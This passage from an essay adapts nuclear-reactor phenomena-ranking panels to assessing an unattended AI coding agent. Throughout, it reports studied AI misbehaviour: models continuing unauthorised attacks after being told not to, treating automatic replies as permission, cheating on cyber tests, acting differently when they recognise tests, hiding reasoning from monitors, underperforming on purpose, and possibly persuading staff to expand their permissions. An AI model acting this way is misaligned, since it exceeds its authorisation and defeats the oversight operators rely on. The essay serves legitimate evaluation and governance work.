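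AISI's results also suggest that ranks themselves can change. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most in early tests, Souly and colleagues added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, so the wording of the permissions clearly matters a great deal for that model. In a reconstruction of the July incident, however, Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work in up to 16 places to indicate that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, and the model kept attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The experiments are too different for a direct comparison, but a panel that had studied only one of these models could easily misjudge the other.

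Astra also did something that neither earlier OpenAI model did. In the same ten scenarios, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No operator was present, so the scaffold always replied with a stock message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs, Astra treated this message as permission. A panel that had ranked phenomena for Sol would have had little reason to list "automated replies taken as approval", just as a panel with only early burnup data had no reason to list the changed pellets. The entry could matter for the overnight agent because its engineer has gone home and can't answer such requests.

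Models' rates of cheating on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, for example by using prohibited shortcuts, have been steadier. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol. If the other two models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, which had 475, differences of this size could easily be chance. A panel that threw out its whole table at every release would therefore waste some of its work.

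### Months of deliberation, weeks between leaders

One of the NRC's ranking exercises took about seven months, from September 2020 to April 2021. Another took about five months, from October 2023 to March 2024, and its report came out in May 2024.

AI developers can overtake one another several times during a five-month exercise. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that rate, the lead would typically change three times in five months. Releases have continued since June. By late November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, listed GPT-6.2 Astra, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, and described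 Google as still accelerating its releases.

These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a new top model may be only slightly better than the last one. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks. That is less than the width of its 90% confidence interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, which is nearly 3 points. Five months of progress at the same rate is harder to dismiss, because it comes to about 6 points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1.

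An exercise also doesn't have to take seven months. The NRC's exercise on chromium-coated cladding took place in April 2019, and the final report was ready in June. The agency says the scope and depth of these exercises depend on how mature a new fuel is and how far it departs from current practice. An AI panel could likewise put more work into a model trained in a new way than into a minor update.

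### Asking what would change each rank

The extended-applicability column is the obvious place to record how long each rank should last. An AI panel would ask whether a new model, scaffold, tool, permission or training method would change the rank, rather than asking about other fuels, cladding and reactors. Members also need a "can't say" option, because a forced "no" would suggest they know the rank will hold when they don't.

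The table below gives a worked example for the misread authorisation entry. The importance ratio of 83, the knowledge ratio of 39 and the nine members' votes are all invented.

| Change | Would the rank change? (yes / no / can't say) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 8 / 0 / 1 | Models differ in whether they ask for permission and how they respond to clear rules |
| New scaffold | 6 / 1 / 2 | The scaffold determines what reply the agent gets when it asks for permission at night |
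| New tool | 1 / 7 / 1 | An email account would help more attempts succeed, whether or not the agent had misread its permissions |
| New permissions | 7 / 2 / 0 | A rule forbidding everything unlisted could make misreading rare |
| New training method | 2 / 0 / 7 | Members don't know how training affects this behaviour |

The panel could require a new vote on an entry whenever at least three members answer "yes" or "can't say" about the change that has occurred. Here, a new tool is the only change that would not trigger a new vote. "Can't say" should count towards a new vote because of cases like training, where only two members expect the rank to change but none is willing to predict that it won't.

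Several things usually change at once. A new model may come with a new training method and a new scaffold, and the company may not know about the new training method. The panel should ask the developer about each possible change and assume it happened if the developer doesn't answer.

### A procedure for updates

A standing panel would save most of the time that a new exercise spends on recruitment, tutorials and definitions. The nine members would agree to serve for, say, two years. About half the seats would change each year, because members who have defended a rank may be slow to give it up. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also favours an independent panel with rotating membership, though for a public registry of how companies and governments would respond to AI emergencies.

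The panel would meet outside its normal schedule if any of these things happened:

- **The company changes the agent.** This includes its model, scaffold, tools and permissions.
- **A similar agent causes an incident elsewhere.** AISI noticed its own incident on 28 July 2026 and had published results from the new test by 28 September, so an incident can lead to useful evidence within about two months.
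- **A test gives a surprising result.** The panel could define this as a result outside the range that most members had predicted.
- **Someone corrects the evidence.** In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. If the panel had relied on such a score, it would need to look again even though the model was the same.

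Mengesha's registry would hold time-stamped "if-then" plans that specify what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. The company could write one for the overnight agent, such as "if a new model completes an unauthorised action in any screening run, the old model stays in use until the panel has voted". Writing the rule in advance makes it harder to relax when a better model is available. Mengesha also warns that monitoring becomes occasional check-ins unless someone keeps funding it, and that false alarms create pressure to relax standards. The plan should therefore name a person and a budget, and the panel should drop triggers that never lead it to change a rank.

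The new vote itself could take about a week:

1. Members privately predict the results of short tests on the new agent.
2. Evaluators run the tests. They also read several complete records from start to finish, looking for behaviour that isn't on the list.
3. Members see the results, then vote on the affected entries in the usual two private rounds.
4. They also vote on one entry, chosen at random, that they had expected to stay the same.

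Reading complete records is the best way to catch a new phenomenon, because voting on old entries would never have revealed that Astra asks for permission. The random entry checks whether the panel's "no" answers are reliable. On the longer list described earlier, voting on only eight affected entries and one random entry would cut each member's votes from 800 to 180.

### Expiry dates

A ranking can go out of date within a year even if the company doesn't change its agent. Strangers' agents may appear on the websites it uses, and attackers may use newer models to write better planted instructions. Each rank therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. The ranks for coordination and planted instructions might last three months. Gaps in monitoring depend mostly on the company's own staffing, so that rank could last a year if the rota stayed the same. These periods are guesses,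 and the panel should shorten them if its ranks often turn out to be wrong.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in December 2026, when it told organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The advice followed AISI's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol failed every time.

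When a rank expires, its knowledge score should lapse before its importance score. The panel for the overnight agent had scored cyber skill as important but well known, so the company planned no new research on it. If the evidence for that knowledge score came from Sol, it would have been a poor guide to Astra. An expired entry should count as poorly known until the panel votes again, which would put cyber skill back among the priorities for testing. Any approval that relied on the old score should lapse too, because otherwise the expiry date would not affect what the company does.

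### Scoring the predictions

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The prediction was wrong, which was easy to see because it was definite. A ranking panel should likewise commit to numerical predictions before any test begins, since people tend to remember being less surprised than they were.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such predictions. If a member gives event $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $n$ predictions is

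$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose one member had given a 10% chance that a 2026 model would solve Zero Energy, and another had given 40%. If a model solved it, they would score 0.81 and 0.36. One question is weak evidence about either of them, because a 10% event should happen one time in ten. After 30 or 40 predictions, the scores would begin to show whose confidence the panel should discount.

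Scoring also requires a record of the test conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a fault in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack. AISI had presumably planned to leave out defenders when it made its prediction, but it hadn't planned the router fault, so the models may have solved an easier problem than AISI intended. A panel should agree in advance that if a test departs from its specification, members can void the prediction only by voting before they see the result.

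The panel should also score its extended-applicability answers against later votes. If members said a new model wouldn't change 12 ranks and later votes changed 5 of them, they are overconfident about how far their rankings extend, and the next new model should get a full ranking exercise.

### Speed against depth

In a one-week update, members who are short of time may repeat their previous votes, especially if they can see them, so the facilitator should withhold the old ranks until everyone has voted once. A short vote on individual entries can also miss a new combination, because a more skilled model's persistence could be more dangerous even if it is no more frequent. The panel should therefore ask again which pairs of phenomena make each other worse, even if this adds a day.

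Waiting for a full exercise also has drawbacks. If it takes five months, the company may get a careful ranking of a model it no longer uses. It could keep the old model until the panel finishes, which is often sensible for an agent that works unattended. But the developer may withdraw the old model, or the old model may be the more dangerous one. In AISI's test, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 reduced the attack rate from 60% to 0.3%. Even if test awareness explains much of that fall, a rule that always favoured the older model would be hard to defend.

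A reasonable compromise is to run the full exercise once a year, with short updates in between. The panel should bring the full exercise forward if a short update changes more than a third of the ranks it covers, or if the evaluators find an important behaviour that isn't on the list. In the meantime, the company could run the new agent under tighter conditions, for example on five nights instead of 20, with someone awake to read the log.

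## Ranking without a validated predictive model

A reactor panel bases its votes on physics that all its members accept. Mass, momentum and energy are conserved, so water that leaves through a broken pipe is no longer in the reactor, and heat from the fuel either stays in the rod or leaves it. Computer codes solve equations for these balances, using details measured over decades of experiments, such as how fast hot cladding oxidises in steam. Engineers can then run the code on an experiment whose result they know and measure the error. In the LOFT test described earlier, the code predicted a maximum cladding temperature that was 120 kelvins too low.

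Engineers also have methods for relating results from a small test facility to a full-sized plant. They can shrink the power and the volume by the same factor but keep the full height, so that gravity drives the water much as it would in the plant. Engineers can estimate many of the errors this introduces. For example, a full-height vessel with a sixtieth of the volume has nearly eight times as much side wall for each litre of water, so heat stored in the metal has too large an effect. Engineers know how steel stores and releases heat, so they can allow for this.

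Nobody has an equivalent method for getting from a test of an AI agent to its behaviour at work. AI evaluators have some of the other supports in part:

| What supports a reactor ranking | The nearest thing in AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Conservation laws | For the agent's behaviour, nothing comparable; for the computers around it, fixed rules about what a command can do |
| Decades of experiments on the same materials | Thousands of quick runs, on models that developers soon replace |
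| Codes compared with experiments | Trend lines for general capability, but no tested code for one agent's behaviour |
| Methods for scaling from facility to plant | Realistic rehearsals, with no formula to correct for the remaining differences |
| Instruments that measure temperature and pressure | Logs of the agent's actions, and written reasoning that may leave things out |

Measurement is still a research problem. *The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Maharaj et al., 2025) sets out research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants. These priorities include precise, repeatable measurement, and the paper describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research. It also notes that tests of a model's values can give very different results depending on simple choices in experimental design.

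### Reactors do not recognise tests

Reactor experiments can also mislead, for instance when an electric heater replaces nuclear fuel. But cladding oxidises at the same rate in a laboratory as in a power plant if the temperature and steam are the same, whereas a language model may behave differently in an evaluation because it infers that it is being tested.

Models are fairly good at spotting tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 746 records. The score was the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers did better than its predecessors. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model considers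 the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compared unprompted awareness in an early and a late version of a model. Both versions came from one experimental run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On a set of alignment tests, the early version identified the situation as an alignment test in its written reasoning 2% of the time, and the late version did so 20.6% of the time, although the training had not included alignment tasks.

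Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, asks how far anyone can trust the results from the remaining 80% of cases, where the model may have been aware of the test without writing it down. The researchers also found that awareness affected behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed test-aware passages from the model's reasoning and fell when they inserted such passages.

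The rise from 2% to 20.6% comes from one run, on a model that newer models have since surpassed, and it counts only the remarks about being tested that the model wrote down. On capability tests, the rate of such remarks stayed at zero throughout. Other work shows that the rate depends heavily on the test and the training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an "extremely low" rate in its tests and treats that rate as a lower bound. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that one stage of an openly available model's training sharply reduced the remarks, and that later reinforcement learning brought them back on every benchmark. The overnight agent's panel therefore shouldn't assume that its agent will recognise a fifth of its tests.

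### What a clean rehearsal can miss

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a simple way to express the problem. If $P_T$ is the rate of some behaviour in tests and $P_D$ is the rate in real use, the evaluation differential is

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the developer claims that the rate in use is at most 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in use is 25%, so the claim is false even though the test result appears to support it.

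If evaluators average results across test-like and ordinary settings, they can't tell whether a model behaves differently in the two, however many tests they run. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One shows a behaviour every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. With equal numbers of tests in each setting, both models average 50%. Evaluators have to report the two settings separately to tell the models apart.

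For the overnight agent, the company's 300 clean rehearsals put an upper bound of about 1% on the rate in rehearsals. Direct evidence about the rate on real nights can come only from real nights, and 20 clean ones would put that upper bound at about 14%. The company could also check how recognisable its rehearsals are by mixing rehearsal records with real ones and asking the model to sort them. A score near 0.5 would be reassuring, though not conclusive. The real records should come from the same family of models, because Li and colleagues found that which model produced a record noticeably affected how test-like it looked.

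A ranking can stay the same despite some of this distortion. In the invented persistence experiment, the rate of unauthorised actions was 1% when the scaffold stopped the agent and 6% when it could keep trying. If test awareness had halved both rates, the real ones would be 2% and 12%, and persistence would still multiply the rate by six. But an agent that spends an hour on an impossible bug has more time to suspect a test than one that stops at the first block. Test awareness might then reduce the rate for persistent agents by a much larger factor, and the experiment would understate the importance of persistence.

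Evaluators can look for this by reading the agent's reasoning, but that may be getting less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying model card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which evaluators told the model to evade monitoring.

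Such a decline affects the panel's votes on explanation more than its votes on the figure of merit, because votes on explanation often depend on the agent's reasoning. Evaluators can still judge the figure of merit without that reasoning by checking whether an outside system accepted an upload. If members called misread authorisation well explained because an older model's reasoning showed the mistake, they would have to look for other evidence with Astra.

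### Does the rank belong to a cause or to a label?

"Evaluation awareness" and "reward hacking" are names for behaviour that looks similar from outside but may have several causes, whereas cladding oxidation is a chemical reaction with known causes. A panel that ranks an entry like "reward hacking" may therefore be ranking a label that covers several different phenomena.

OpenAI's later analysis of the 2025 training run shows how much the choice of label can matter. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, defines metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, even when the model has no clear view on whether it is being tested. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests, but remarks about alignment tests never appeared on the capability tests. A panel that listed alignment-test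 awareness instead of metagaming would therefore not have recorded the increase on capability tests.

Incentives also affected several measures of awareness. In one test of deliberate underperformance, these measures rose during training when the model learned that a high score would block its release, but not in a version where a low score would block it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found a similar problem with reward-seeking, the pursuit of whatever a grader rewards. The visible signs stayed roughly flat in most comparisons between an early and a late version of a model, but a method that did not depend on written reasoning suggested that the underlying tendency had grown. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which studied 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness they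 measure.

The objection is much stronger against some uses of a ranking than others. Suppose the scaffold stops work on a bug after the first block, and unauthorised actions become much rarer. The company can use that result without knowing whether the agent kept trying because of its training, its instructions or a belief that it was in a test. The rank for persistence was therefore useful for this agent and this scenario. The company would need to know the cause before it retrained the model or assumed that the rank would hold in a different job. Splitting an entry by cause, when the causes need different remedies, helps only if evaluators can tell the causes apart, and at present they often can't.

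### Judging importance without equations

The overnight agent's panel has no equivalent of a reactor simulation code, so a critic could fairly ask what basis its members have for saying that persistence doubles the rate of unauthorised actions.

Nuclear engineers developed PIRT to direct work when their knowledge is incomplete. The 2001 panel's tables were useful for planning research even though the panel gave fuel relocation in whole-plant calculations a knowledge ratio of 0. But the gap in the panel's knowledge was fairly narrow. Its members didn't know how the broken fuel would move, but they did know that more fuel in one place would produce more heat there, and they had codes for tracking that heat. An AI panel may be unsure both how an agent will behave and what that behavior will lead the agent to do next.

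Another reply is that the table records poor understanding openly, in a separate column. This answers the objection that ranking requires the panel to claim more knowledge than it has, but it doesn't make the importance votes any better. If members call nearly every behaviour "unknown", the knowledge ratio no longer distinguishes the entries, and the priorities depend entirely on importance, which is the judgement in doubt.

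The doubt isn't equally serious for every entry, however. If $a$ is the probability that the agent attempts an unauthorised action on a given night, and $s$ is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds once it has started trying, the probability of a completed action is

$$r = a \times s \leq s$$

Persistence and reward hacking mostly affect $a$, for which there is no good theory. The sandbox and the filter mostly affect $s$, and engineers can often trace what these safeguards do line by line. The panel's votes on safeguards therefore have a firmer basis than its votes on the agent's tendencies.

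Restricting the agent also makes the scenario easier to assess. In the earlier invented example, the agent succeeded on 5% of the nights when it tried, so a new model that tried every night would have an overall rate of 5%. Suppose the company copies the permitted websites to its own servers each evening and cuts the agent's connection to the internet. If this lowers $s$ to 0.1%, then by the inequality the overall rate can't exceed 0.1%, however often the agent tries, so the company can put an upper limit on the risk without predicting $a$.

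This is the best reply to the second objection, but it has drawbacks. The agent can't look up anything the company failed to copy, and it will fix fewer bugs. The company also has to measure $s$, which means asking the agent to try its hardest to get out. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on purpose without detection when told to. A model that did this without being told would make the barrier look stronger than it was.

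### A coding agent nobody could justify deploying

A trial shows what restricting a system can achieve in a hypothetical case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write some of the robots' software. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker.

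The team began with Google DeepMind's published safety case for the underlying model and found that it didn't apply to the robot company's situation. DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, with Google's own oversight in place. It also concerned severe harm, which an earlier review took to mean more than $1 billion, whereas the robot company wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

As first framed, the case for deployment was "unmakeable". The team limited the agent to product development, widened the definition of the system to include the whole software process and the robots' surroundings, and added controls. They also replaced the decision to deploy with a smaller one, whether to pay for better controls and more evidence, and the case became feasible. The team had little evidence that the new controls would work, so the trial left open whether the company could have used the agent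 safely. But it shows that people who can't predict a system well enough for one decision may still know enough for a less dangerous one.

### Two views of established safety practice

Barrett and colleagues think a good safety case is necessary but no longer enough to show that anyone understands the system. Developers write safety cases under time pressure, and AI tools can now produce convincing ones that no person has thought through. Barrett and colleagues therefore want decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, predict how it would change, and challenge it.

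They also want decision-makers to list what they don't understand and to record, for each item, whether they grasp it and whether their decision depends on it. In the robot trial, one item was the origin of a claimed probability of 1 in 10,000. The decision-maker recorded no understanding of it at all, although the decision depended on it. The decision-maker then had to close the gap, give good reasons for relying on someone else's understanding, or decline to decide.

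These questions resemble a PIRT's two votes, but they apply to the manager rather than the panel. A panel might understand persistence well and give its table to a manager who doesn't. The company could ask the manager to fill in such a list for every flagged row before approving any nights. This is still a proposal because nobody took the tests of understanding that the team designed.

Feakins and colleagues argue instead that the main fault is that much of the work on frontier AI safety cases has borrowed the name from older industries without enough of the method. They want developers to adopt more of that method, including a running log of hazards, efforts to reduce them from early design until retirement, and a named person who decides whether to accept each remaining risk. They concede that many quantitative methods may be hard to apply to frontier AI. They expect this to be especially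 true of formal mathematical proof for large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted its practicality even for modest software. But they note that safety engineers also accept qualitative arguments, and they believe other techniques will transfer.

The two papers agree more than they differ. Like Feakins and colleagues, Barrett and colleagues build on an existing safety-case method, and neither paper depends on AI having a counterpart to a reactor code. Both leave room for a PIRT, which relies on judgement and written reasons, but they would use it differently. Feakins and colleagues' emphasis on early design is a reason to convene the panel before the developer has finished training, when the panel's ranks could still influence the model. The panel would then have no finished agent to observe, so its importance votes would be even less certain. Barrett and colleagues' approach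 suits a panel that meets later, because it allows the decision to be narrowed to what the panel's knowledge can support.

Hatz is less worried about a poor fit between the fields. She argues that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. She is writing about governance, but the same could be true of a ranking method. If two AI panels with the same briefing produced unrelated rankings, developers would learn to spend their money on basic measurement first.

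### The row nobody wrote

Voters can't rank a phenomenon that is missing from the list, and specialists can fail to predict one. Hobbhahn reports that one model regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it, which he had not predicted for 2025. It took OpenAI's researchers extensive manual reading to find that "watchers" and "scoreboard" had come to refer to oversight in a model's reasoning. An automatic search for "test" would have missed those words.

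Reactor panels also miss things, as the unexpected changes in heavily used fuel showed, but they can use physics to notice some omissions. If more heat enters a test rig than engineers can account for, they know they have missed something or measured something wrongly. Panels ranking an AI agent's behaviour can't make this kind of check, because that behaviour has no total that must balance.

As a rough substitute for a validated predictive model, evaluators could reduce every listed phenomenon as far as they can and run the agent again. If it still completes unauthorised actions in, say, 5 of 300 runs, either the reductions didn't work or the list is incomplete, and reviewers can read those five records closely. Finding no unauthorised actions would be less informative, because that result would still be consistent with a rate of up to 1%, and the runs could miss behaviour that occurs only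 outside tests.

Reading about other fields can also help. Barrett and colleagues compared their robot case with a British security agency's report on employees who betray their organisations, and realised they had not considered whether the agent might influence staff or help a malicious person gain access to systems and data. The overnight agent's list has the same gap. For example, the agent's morning report might persuade the engineer to let it upload packages in future. The figure of merit would never count those uploads, because they would then be authorised. The fault lies in how the panel defined the scenario and the outcome, so adding a row to the table wouldn't fix it.

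Restricting the agent offers some protection even against phenomena that nobody has thought of. Cutting the internet connection blocks every route that needs it, whether or not the route is on the list, but it doesn't block a route through the engineer. Barrett and colleagues worried that if they had failed to imagine the ways the system could go wrong, any evaluation might be inadequate, and someone would eventually have to decide whether to use the agent without knowing that it was safe.
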